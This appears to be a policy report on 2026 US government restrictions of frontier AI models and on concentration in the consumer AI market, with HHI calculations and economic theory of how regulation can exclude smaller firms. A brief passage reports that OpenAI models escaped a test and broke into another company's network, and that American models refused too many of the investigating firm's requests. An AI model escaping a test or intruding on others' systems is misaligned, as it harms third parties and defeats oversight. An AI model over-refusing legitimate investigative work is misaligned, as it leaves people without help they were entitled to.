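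A company's cooperation is also hard to call voluntary when it has just seen what happened to a competitor. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI must have noticed the treatment of Anthropic. The administration cleared a wider launch in early July, and GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July.

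Experts criticised Gold Eagle for a different reason, telling Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises about it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. The government takes part in reviewing applications for the top tier of Anthropic's October scheme. This is a smaller role than CNBC's sources had described, but it means that officials help choose some of Anthropic's customers.

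On 4 August the White House went through its framework for reviewing models before release with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but it did not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Sources told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, companies would have to limit their employees' access to the model and log who used it. This would briefly restrict how developers use their best models privately. So far, companies have policed that use themselves.

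In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

### The request to pause cryptography research

The government is also involved in research that no customer has seen. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It was unclear whether all the companies paused.

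In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

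The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei had also claimed, more broadly, that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of the government's approach. If he is right, developers face something close to the compulsory licensing that the June order disclaimed.

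Secrecy is easier to defend for the cryptographic findings than for the August framework, because attackers would benefit from details of an unrepaired weakness but not from the rules for appealing against a decision.

### A check on the laboratories, or a system of favours?

These events can be read as the state beginning to limit the power of companies nobody elected. Anthropic was worth more than $900 billion when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its newest models (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*, 2026). OpenAI had to change its launch plans. Neither company wanted these restrictions, so the restrictions are poor examples of an industry getting the regulation it asked for.

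But the government left the companies' control in place and added its own. Anthropic still sets the prices, designs the filters and can turn customers away. Where officials also have a say, a customer needs permission from both the company and the government, and a second veto can only reduce the number of people with access. To widen access, the government would have to make companies supply more customers or pay them to do so. The June order's instruction to help hospitals and banks is a small step in that direction.

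The shutdown also gave large companies a reason to write standards together. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have been useful in June, when there was no agreed way to judge Amazon's report. Anthropic has invited other developers to join, but those that don't could later face a standard that their largest competitors designed.

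The other interpretation is that state control favours whoever officials approve. For four days in June, the organisations in Lutnick's annex could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their software while their competitors could not, and the government did not publish the list. Four days is too short to change a market, but a permanent arrangement could give approved firms a lasting advantage in security. It would also give the supplier good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials, because its customers would need their approval.

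Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secret framework, though many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it and so avoid the 30-day wait. If one of them later built a much better model, it would have to guess whether the model had crossed an undisclosed threshold.

There are grounds for suspecting political favouritism, but no proof. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. In August the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a set of requests for government records about the reviews. The group cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies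 donated to his political causes, and raised the concern that donations could affect decisions about AI. OpenAI had no comparable public feud with the administration and still had to limit GPT-5.6 for 13 days. But Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and its customers lost a product they were already using.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Senator Gillibrand's office published, five Democratic senators asked the administration for its standards for restricting a model, its appeals process, and an explanation of how developers with comparable models would get consistent treatment. This information would make favouritism easier to detect. Without it, a company that receives an unfavourable decision can't tell whether its model failed a test or its executives offended someone, so it may try to fix both problems.

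### Dependence on another country's decisions

People outside the United States had particular reason to object because the June order singled them out. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, wrote that the order angered Europeans and hurt the people defending computer systems. The order also undercut the administration's own programme, created by Trump in July 2025, to sell allies complete packages of American AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argued that the programme already faced other countries' growing ambitions for "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over the AI they rely on.

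Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, argued for sovereign AI that same month. He has a commercial interest in it, because Cohere sells models that governments and companies can run on their own systems, but his argument is still a serious one. A foreign hospital that relies on a hosted American model depends on the US government as well as the model's developer. In June that government interrupted a service within hours, for reasons it did not fully explain, and foreign customers could not vote it out. Even if another interruption is unlikely, a hospital might sensibly pay for protection against one.

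The risk to foreigners could grow if developers build reliable nationality checks. In June, Americans lost Fable 5 too, because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality. A company with such a check could keep its American customers next time, and the government would then face less pressure at home to restore access abroad.

The risk that Washington could cut off access to an AI model is a good argument for having a substitute, but a weaker one for building a national champion in every country. Washington can't remotely switch off an open-weight model that runs on a hospital's own hardware, no matter who trained it. A domestic developer could offer support and future versions, but it might still need American chips, and its customers would depend on decisions made by the company and their own government.

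Some of the best substitutes are Chinese, so the senators worried about censorship and espionage. They cited a case from July, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into another company's network. That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests.

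## How concentrated is the consumer AI market, and why?

When a company or government withdraws a model, how much customers lose depends on what else they can use. Consumers can choose among several capable chatbots, but ChatGPT has a much larger market share than any other.

### How many people use each service

No single source measures all the main services, so the table below combines several. The web visits are estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb, published in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). The survey figures come from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). The user counts come from International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). OpenAI and Google reported the counts for their own products, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated Claude's.

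| Service | Web visits, October 2026 | US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | Latest user count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.05 billion | 44% | 1.2 billion a week (November) |
| Gemini | 2.64 billion | 24% | Over 1 billion a month (August) |
| Claude | 1.25 billion | 6% | About 245 million a month (May) |
| DeepSeek | 373 million | Not listed | – |
| Grok | 204 million | 8% | – |
| Microsoft Copilot | 80 million | 17% | – |
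| Meta AI | Not counted | 14% | – |

Counts of web visits exclude people who use an assistant inside another product. Copilot received 0.7 per cent of the visits, although about one American adult in six uses it, because most of its use happens inside Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft 365. Momentic leaves out Meta AI for the same reason. Pew's survey includes both, but it counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it every day. The survey also predates much of Claude's growth, since Claude's web visits more than doubled between February and March.

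User counts are hard to compare because OpenAI reports weekly users and Google reports monthly ones. Outside estimates can differ greatly from a company's own figures. According to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May. Google reported 950 million for July.

None of these figures covers Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. These appear on nearly four in ten American searches, according to Similarweb data reported in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Google's share would be much larger if reading these summaries counted as using AI.

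The table also gives little information about China. DeepSeek received 73.2 per cent of Chinese visits to the seven chatbots that Momentic tracks, but Momentic does not track larger domestic services such as Doubao.

Revenue would show which companies people pay, but Momentic found no public source that measures it consistently across chatbots. Sensor Tower expected users to spend a total of more than $4.2 billion in AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from $1.83 billion a year earlier, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). Claude had the highest proportion of paying users, at 13 per cent.

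### How the index changes with the definition of the market

Using October's worldwide web visits, the HHI is:

56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² ≈ 3,970

ChatGPT alone contributes about 3,200 of this. Other ways of measuring the market give very different results.

| What counts as the market | Date | ChatGPT's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots | September 2026 | Over 81% | Above 6,560 |
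| US web visits, seven chatbots | October 2026 | 62.9% | About 4,460 |
| Worldwide web visits, seven chatbots | October 2026 | 56.6% | About 3,970 |
| Monthly users worldwide | May 2026 | 46.4% | 3,030–3,100 |
| Chatbots that US adults ever use | February 2026 | 37.9% | About 2,310 |

The figure for sessions comes from the research firm Graphite, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). It is high because people open the ChatGPT app very often. Graphite estimated 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, about ten times the number of visits to ChatGPT's website. The figure for monthly users is much lower because it counts each person once per service, however often they return.

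The last row uses Pew's survey. Respondents could name several chatbots and their answers add up to 116 per cent, so ChatGPT's 44 per cent becomes a 37.9 per cent share (44/116). This row has the lowest index, partly because it includes Copilot and Meta AI. Copilot runs on models from both OpenAI and Microsoft. If OpenAI's models answered every Copilot request, OpenAI's share would be 52.6 per cent and the index about 3,420. These figures are upper limits, but they show that there is less choice among models than among apps.

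The index is above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, under every definition. Markets with similar scores can still be very different. Italy's index for September was about 3,960, almost the same as the worldwide figure. But in Italy, Gemini had 44.8 per cent of visits and ChatGPT 43.5, while worldwide ChatGPT has more than twice as many visits as its nearest rival.

### Concentration has fallen since early 2025

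The same web data show a large fall in concentration, most of it between October 2025 and April 2026.

| | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's share of visits | 76.5% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 56.6% |
| HHI | 6,040 | 5,580 | 4,740 | 3,840 | 3,920 | 3,970 |

App data show a similar fall. ChatGPT's share of the app market dropped from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent a year later, while Gemini and Grok gained, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia in Fortune (2026). That would take the index from about 5,100 to about 3,000. Graphite's figures are less encouraging, because ChatGPT's sessions started growing again in July 2026 and no rival had reached 10 per cent by September.

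The consumer AI market went from one dominant company to three large ones as ChatGPT lost share of web visits to Gemini and Claude. Gemini and Claude's combined share rose from 7 per cent in February 2025 to 36.4 per cent in October 2026. Smaller services gained almost nothing, as the share held by the three most-visited services only fell from 94 to 93 per cent over the same period, although Claude replaced DeepSeek among them.

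Perplexity, which sends its users' questions to other companies' models, lost 60 per cent of its web visits in the year to October. Critics expect safety rules to drive out companies of this kind, but Perplexity was losing visitors before the government restricted any model. It may be doing better than its web visits suggest, because The Next Web reports that its monthly app users in the United States nearly doubled over a year.

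### Chips, cloud and models

A chatbot company depends on the markets for chips, data centres and AI models, all of which are needed before anyone can build an app. Each of these markets has its own leaders.

Nvidia is by far the most important chip supplier. In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's competition authority warned that the industry depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, because developers who have written for CUDA find it hard to switch. Google's own chips are the main alternative. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, reports that the total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom, which helps design them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google is therefore a real competitor to Nvidia, but it also makes a leading chatbot.

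Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. Even at 30 per cent each, the two contribute 1,800 to the index, so this market is highly concentrated whatever the other firms' shares. For AI in particular, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, said that three companies control two-thirds of computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

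The market for models is more competitive at the top, though few companies take part. Google is active in all four markets, which the index for chatbots does not measure. Equal gains in share by Gemini and Claude would have different consequences, because Anthropic has to buy much of its computing power from competitors.

### Why the market is concentrated without safety rules

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described competition among the leading developers as fierce, but they also found strong economies of scale that could concentrate the market later. A developer pays for training a model once, however many people use it. If F is that fixed cost, c the cost of serving one customer and q the number of customers, the average cost per customer is:

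F/q + c

Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on training. With 500 million customers, that comes to $10 each, but with 50 million it comes to $100. A company with fewer customers must therefore charge more, accept losses or train a weaker model. Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope. One general-purpose model can write letters, answer medical questions and produce software, so its developer can recover the cost of training from many markets. They worry that the market could tip towards one company, and that companies active at several stages of production could use their control of one stage to hold back rivals at another.

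These effects are weaker in AI than in most software, because every answer uses computing power. One more user adds very little to the cost of running a search engine or word processor, while a reasoning model working on a hard problem can cost its provider a noticeable amount. A developer with ten times as many users therefore pays much more to serve them.

Fixed costs are still very high. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. West (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year.

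Even a well-funded newcomer may not get enough computing power, because chips are scarce and the largest buyers are often also the companies that rent out computing power. Developers have therefore formed partnerships with cloud companies. By April 2024 the UK authority had identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the largest of these, which were Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity and rights to a share of revenue, while the developers had committed to spending much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and for its rivals to get computing power.

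But OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become serious competitors to Google without this money. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel said in a talk summarised by Princeton University that deals between start-ups and large technology companies promote competition but also reinforce the large companies' power. Microsoft owns 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Tech Policy Press reports evidence that protecting its cloud business was a key motive for the investment.

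Companies that already have large audiences also have an advantage in distribution, the ways a product reaches people. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* lists the places where people now find AI assistants: Gemini in Google Search, Gmail, Chrome and Android; Copilot in Windows; and Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. A newcomer has to persuade people to visit a website or install an app, while Google can add a button to one they already use. In September 2025, a US judge who had earlier ruled that Google illegally monopolised search barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for Gemini as well as for Search.

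Distribution explains only part of an assistant's market share. OpenAI had no phone or search engine when ChatGPT became the market leader, and Copilot still has far fewer American users than ChatGPT even though Microsoft builds it into Windows. Many people will try a built-in assistant, but they may prefer another one for work they care about.

User data may also help the leaders. An article published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a feedback loop in which a company uses what it learns about its users to serve them better, which attracts more users. This effect seems limited so far, since Claude's share of web visits grew from 1.4 to 11.7 per cent in 20 months even though ChatGPT had far more users to learn from throughout. The advantage could grow as chatbots store more information about each person, because anyone who switched would have to start again with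 a chatbot that had no record of them.

### How secure is the leaders' position?

The lead in model quality has changed hands repeatedly. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of models' abilities, Google took the lead from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it 16 days later. In November 2026 the two highest-ranked models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that was sure of its customers would have less reason to release new models this quickly. But the lead has passed among the same few companies, which is better evidence of competition among them than of opportunities for newcomers.

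Falling prices help newcomers more. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year, and cited earlier estimates from about 3 to 1,000 times a year, depending on the task and the method.

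If costs fall 13-fold in a year, they fall about 3.6-fold in six months. A developer six months behind could then match the leader's present ability for about 28 per cent of today's cost. This makes it hard for anyone to keep charging high prices for the same quality.

The falling cost of a given level of ability does not make the best models cheap. OpenAI's main model cost $30 per million tokens (word fragments) of output in May, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $10 in October, according to Momentic. But Sol is the middle model of its family, and the top one, GPT-6 Astra, cost $50. Anthropic's computing bill grew enormously even as the cost of any fixed level of ability fell sharply. Few newcomers can afford to build today's best model, though they can increasingly afford to offer one as good as the best of a year or two ago.

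The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading closed models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 90.1 per cent on the science test GPQA Diamond, against 93.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a programming test. Epoch AI found in 2025 that even the smaller models that run on a consumer's own graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep an advantage without continual improvement.

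DeepSeek's own chatbot, however, received just 1 per cent of American chatbot visits in October. Most people use chatbots for free, so a lower price per token gives them little reason to switch, and some may distrust a Chinese service. Businesses that buy millions of answers gain more from lower prices. An app that runs on an open-weight model can pass some of the savings on to its users, who may not know which model it uses. Chatbot rankings don't count this use, so DeepSeek's share probably understates the influence of open-weight models on the market.

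The influence of published models also depends on developers continuing to release new ones, because a model that nobody updates will be far behind within two years. Wheeler has argued that large technology companies used openness to grow and then closed their systems to protect their position, according to a summary by PYMNTS.

### Four ways the market could develop

The market leaders' future depends on whether models become interchangeable and whether competitive ones stay expensive to build. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) combines these two questions into four scenarios.

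| Scenario | How different are the models? | Capital needed | Who would do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Mostly interchangeable | Low | Makers of apps, and companies that control distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Mostly interchangeable | High | Owners of infrastructure, with some room for app makers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Different in specialised fields | Low | Companies with valuable data about an industry |
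| Big AI | Different | High | The leading laboratories and large technology companies |

Gahntz names the first scenario after generic medicines, which many firms can make cheaply once a patent expires. In the second, models resemble crude oil. Buyers care little which company produced it, but drilling takes a lot of capital. Only the Big AI scenario would justify investors' very high valuations of the leading laboratories. Chip makers and owners of computing power do well in all four scenarios. Each scenario carries some risk of excessive concentration, though in different parts of the industry.

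Today's market has features of several scenarios. Capital requirements at the frontier fit either Brent Crude AI or Big AI, depending on whether customers will keep paying extra for the newest model. For everyday questions, where an older or open-weight model is good enough, the market already looks more like Generic AI.

These differences affect how much harm a badly designed safety rule could do. In Big AI, few companies could afford to enter anyway, so a licence costing several million dollars would exclude almost nobody else from building frontier models. In Generic AI, the same licence could be the main barrier to entry because everything else would be cheap. The worry about regulation therefore becomes more serious as evidence grows that AI is becoming cheap and interchangeable. Critics are at least consistent on this point if they argue that open-weight models would soon break the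 leaders' hold without government intervention. It is harder to blame both computing costs and safety rules for the same lack of frontier developers, because high computing costs would already keep most companies out.

### How a bust could enlarge the leaders

Concentration could also rise if investors lose confidence. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a collapse like those in the railroad industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

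American railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026), and annual spending peaked at $400 million in the early 1870s, nearly 5 per cent of the economy. Hundreds of railroads went bankrupt after the panic of 1893, and financiers such as J.P. Morgan used the bankruptcies to consolidate the industry, according to the business blog Digital Tonto. Many farmers and small businesses could reach their markets by only one line and had to accept its prices.

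The comparison works because AI companies have different sources of money. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have paid for much of their investment out of profits from other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside investors. If those investors withdrew, a start-up might have to sell itself to a company that could wait for conditions to improve. If Google acquired Anthropic and kept all of Claude's visitors, the worldwide HHI would rise by 2 × 24.7 × 11.7, or about 580 points, to roughly 4,550. If Microsoft bought OpenAI, the HHI would rise by only about 80 points, because few people visit Copilot's website, but the purchase would join the most popular chatbot to one of the largest cloud companies.

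A bust might also help newcomers. Bankrupt companies would sell their chips and data centres, and computing power could become cheap, although the buyers might be the same large companies, which would have the cash. The large companies face some risk too. West cites Morgan Stanley's projection that large technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash, so they will also need to borrow.

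Governments would face pressure to rescue failing companies. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges them to prepare to refuse. A rescue limited to companies considered too important to fail would favour the largest, so government policy would increase concentration even without a safety rule.

### How much concentration is left for regulation to explain?

Almost all of today's concentration arose without controls on access. ChatGPT had 76.5 per cent of chatbot visits in February 2025, 16 months before the federal government first restricted access to a commercial model. The concentration index then fell by more than a third before the restrictions began, and it has risen by only about 130 points since April 2026. That rise is hard to attribute to access rules, because the companies that gained share were OpenAI and Anthropic, the two whose models the government had restricted.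 Anthropic's newest models were unavailable for much of June, yet Claude's monthly web visits stayed close to a billion from May to September.

The figures do not rule out every effect of regulation. Concentration might have fallen further without safety rules, and market share data omit start-ups that gave up before launching a product. Rules that took effect in 2026 may also need several years to change who enters the market. But training costs, scarce chips and existing distribution are enough to explain why a few companies lead. Safety rules could plausibly have more effect on which companies compete behind the leaders, because falling prices and open-weight models have made it much cheaper to match what the best models could do slightly earlier.

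## How can a safety rule shut out smaller firms?

A safety rule that barely affects the leading companies could drive smaller ones out of the market, even if nobody intended it to. A leading company could also seek such a rule to shut out competitors, and economists have worked out when that would be profitable.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways for a dominant firm to weaken its competitors. It can cut prices until they give up, but it then loses money immediately, and faster than they do, for uncertain profits later. It can instead raise their costs. Rivals with higher costs produce less, so the dominant firm can immediately raise its price or take some of their customers, even if none of them closes. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which could exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost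 nothing.

The model has one large firm that sets the price and many small ones that accept it. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer) by ΔMC. If the large firm keeps its output the same, the market price rises by:

ΔP = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here σ is the large firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers respond to price, and εₛ measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price. The large firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than ΔP. If it has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the price rises by half of ΔMC. A rule that adds $2 a month to the small firms' cost of serving each subscriber would then raise the monthly price by $1, and the large firm would gain if it could comply for less than $1 a month per subscriber.

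The gain shrinks if customers can easily leave the market. With ε at 9 instead of 1, the same rule would raise the price by only 20 cents. Consumer AI may be closer to this case, because people can switch to open-weight models or foreign services that the rule does not cover.

Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory deals with variable costs, which grow with output. Many compliance duties impose fixed costs instead. An annual audit does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives small firms no reason to raise their prices. It helps the leading firms only if it is expensive enough to make some small firms close or keep new ones from starting.

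A dominant firm can also raise its rivals' costs without a law, for example by persuading suppliers not to serve them. An AI developer that supplies its rivals can refuse to serve them, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Claude from Windsurf.

### Fixed costs and exemptions

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for an annual audit and a small compliance team, which together cost $2 million a year whatever the developer's size. The table gives this cost as a share of the developer's annual budget, with and without an exemption for small firms.

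| Developer's annual budget | No exemption | Exemption below $50 million | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| $60 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Without an exemption, the law costs the smallest developer 250 times as large a share of its budget as it costs the biggest. With the lower exemption, the smallest developer pays nothing, but the $60 million company still pays 3.3 per cent. Under the same exemption, a company whose budget grew from $49 million to $51 million would go from paying nothing to paying almost 4 per cent, so it might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger competitor.

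The higher exemption reduces the jump to about 0.4 per cent. It also exempts more developers from the law, which is a problem if a fairly cheap model can be dangerous. Charging everyone 0.04 per cent would be fairer, but the $20 million company would then pay $8,000, and someone else would have to pay for the rest of its audit.

In his Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson predicts that Anthropic could satisfy a federal approval process based on model size while start-ups could not. But a size threshold would normally exempt start-ups that train small models or build on other companies' models. It would most threaten the few start-ups trying to train large models with little money.

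### Waiting for approval

A rule can also delay a company's release. Suppose a developer has a model six months ahead of its competitors, and a regulator takes 60 days to review it before release. If competitors can catch up without waiting for a review themselves, the developer loses a third of its lead. A leading company could therefore lose more from the review than from a $2 million audit, and would then have good reason to oppose the review.

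The result changes if competitors' models need the same review. Those models also reach the market 60 days late, so the leader still has six months to sell the better model, and the delay mostly affects customers. A review hurts the leader most when its challengers are exempt or foreign, but it protects the leader if challengers have to wait longer than the leader did.

Waiting is usually harder for a new company. An established developer can keep selling its previous model, but a start-up with one product may have no income until the regulator approves it. The $20 million company in the example above would spend about $3.3 million during a 60-day wait, which is more than the audit costs per year. An unpredictable wait is worse, because investors can't tell how much money the company will need.

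Airline regulation in the United States is a historical example. In 1975 the Ford administration proposed a bill to speed up regulatory procedures. The White House acknowledged in a fact sheet on the bill, *Aviation Act of 1975* (1975), that slow procedures had tended to protect existing airlines from new competition.

### Standards based on an incumbent's methods

A rule might require developers to record every prompt and be able to disable a model within an hour. A company that runs its models on its own servers can probably do both already. A company that sells models for hospitals to run on their own computers would have to build a remote connection to those computers, and might lose the customers who chose it for privacy.

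Salop and Scheffman cite an older case with the same structure. According to the economist Oliver Williamson, an agreement that set the same wages across an industry raised costs more for small firms than for the dominant firms, because the small firms relied more on labour and less on capital.

Even if regulators copy a standard from the leading companies in good faith, it may outlast its usefulness. Dickinson argues that American rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid it, which leaves old rules in force after the technology has changed. A standard that specifies a result, such as how often a model must refuse dangerous requests, leaves companies free to find other methods. But it is harder to write because regulators need a reliable way to measure the result.

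### Liability and insurance

Erickson prefers liability to audits because audits impose fixed costs that a start-up can't absorb, while liability grows with the harm a product does. This argument works well when harms are common and limited. A chatbot with a thousand users will give bad medical advice to far fewer people than one with a hundred million. The argument is weaker for disasters, because a small company's model could help someone do as much damage as a large company's.

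A small company that caused a disaster would probably go bankrupt before it had compensated the victims. Since it can't lose more than it owns, it also has too little reason to be careful. Legislators can address both problems by requiring insurance, but this can shut out small firms. An airline reform bill that a Senate committee approved in 1977 would have required airlines to have substantial liability insurance and a bond in case they failed to provide the service they had sold. Ascik (1978), in *Airline Deregulation*, reports that the requirement was aimed especially at new and small airlines, even though the bill's main purpose was to make entry easier.

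To continue the invented example, suppose the law requires $100 million of insurance and the annual premium is 3 per cent of that, or $3 million. The premium would take 15 per cent of the small developer's budget and 0.06 per cent of the large one's. The real difference could be greater. Insurers have little evidence about how often a new company's models cause harm, so they may charge it more or refuse to cover it, while a large company may be allowed to rely on its own assets instead of buying insurance.

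An insurer's refusal can also be a useful warning. If nobody will insure a model because it could plausibly cause a disaster, the rule may be meant to keep that model off the market. The refusal is unfair to a newcomer if the insurer would cover an equally dangerous model from a better-known company.

### Duties that open-weight developers cannot meet

An open-weight developer can test a model before release and publish the results. But it can't control the model afterwards, so a rule that requires such control, for example by checking users or making everyone install a safer version, amounts to a ban on releasing the weights.

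Even wealthy developers face this problem. Erickson considers Meta's open models the most exposed to federal regulation, although Meta is one of the world's richest companies. An exemption for small developers would therefore not help the small firms that host or adapt a large company's open-weight models. These firms could comply with every rule and still lose their supply of new models.

A legislator could instead assign each duty to whoever can perform it. The original developer would test the model, and a company that hosts it would check customers and respond to misuse. This would preserve much of the open-weight market, but nobody would supervise people who run the model at home. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, that gap might be a good reason to forbid publishing its weights, even though the ban would reduce competition.

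### The web after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers some of the best evidence on how a protective rule affects competition. It became enforceable on 25 May 2018 and limits how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines the GDPR's effect on companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video.

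They scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between late May and early December 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. Each scan recorded which suppliers' web addresses each site contacted. They then calculated each supplier's share of all the links between websites and suppliers.

| | Change one week after the deadline | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website | −15% | About 0 |
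| HHI, all suppliers | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising suppliers per website | −24% | −6% |
| HHI, advertising suppliers | +25% | +6% |

Websites used fewer suppliers and were more likely to keep the big ones. When websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's before the deadline dropped one of them, they kept Google's in 98.9 per cent of cases. When the researchers left out Google and Facebook, the HHI fell slightly.

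With advertising, video and visitor statistics treated as one market, the concentration index rose by only 25 points to 171, far below the level that regulators call highly concentrated. But among suppliers of visitor statistics alone, it rose by 239 points from an already high 4,116.

The study has no clean control group, because the GDPR also affected foreign websites with European visitors. Its best evidence for a causal effect is the timing, since three-quarters of the fall in suppliers happened within a few days of the deadline. The later recovery is harder to interpret, because the number of suppliers per website had already been growing before the GDPR, and regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because the effect on competition was temporary, or because they noticed that nobody was enforcing the law.

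Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because those suppliers offered better products or lower legal risk. Suppliers' compliance costs do not seem to have been the main cause of the effect. The same could happen in AI even if small suppliers were exempt, because their customers would still face legal risk. A bank that is liable for its chatbot's mistakes may choose OpenAI over an exempt start-up because the choice would be easier to defend in court.

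### Forty years without a new trunk airline

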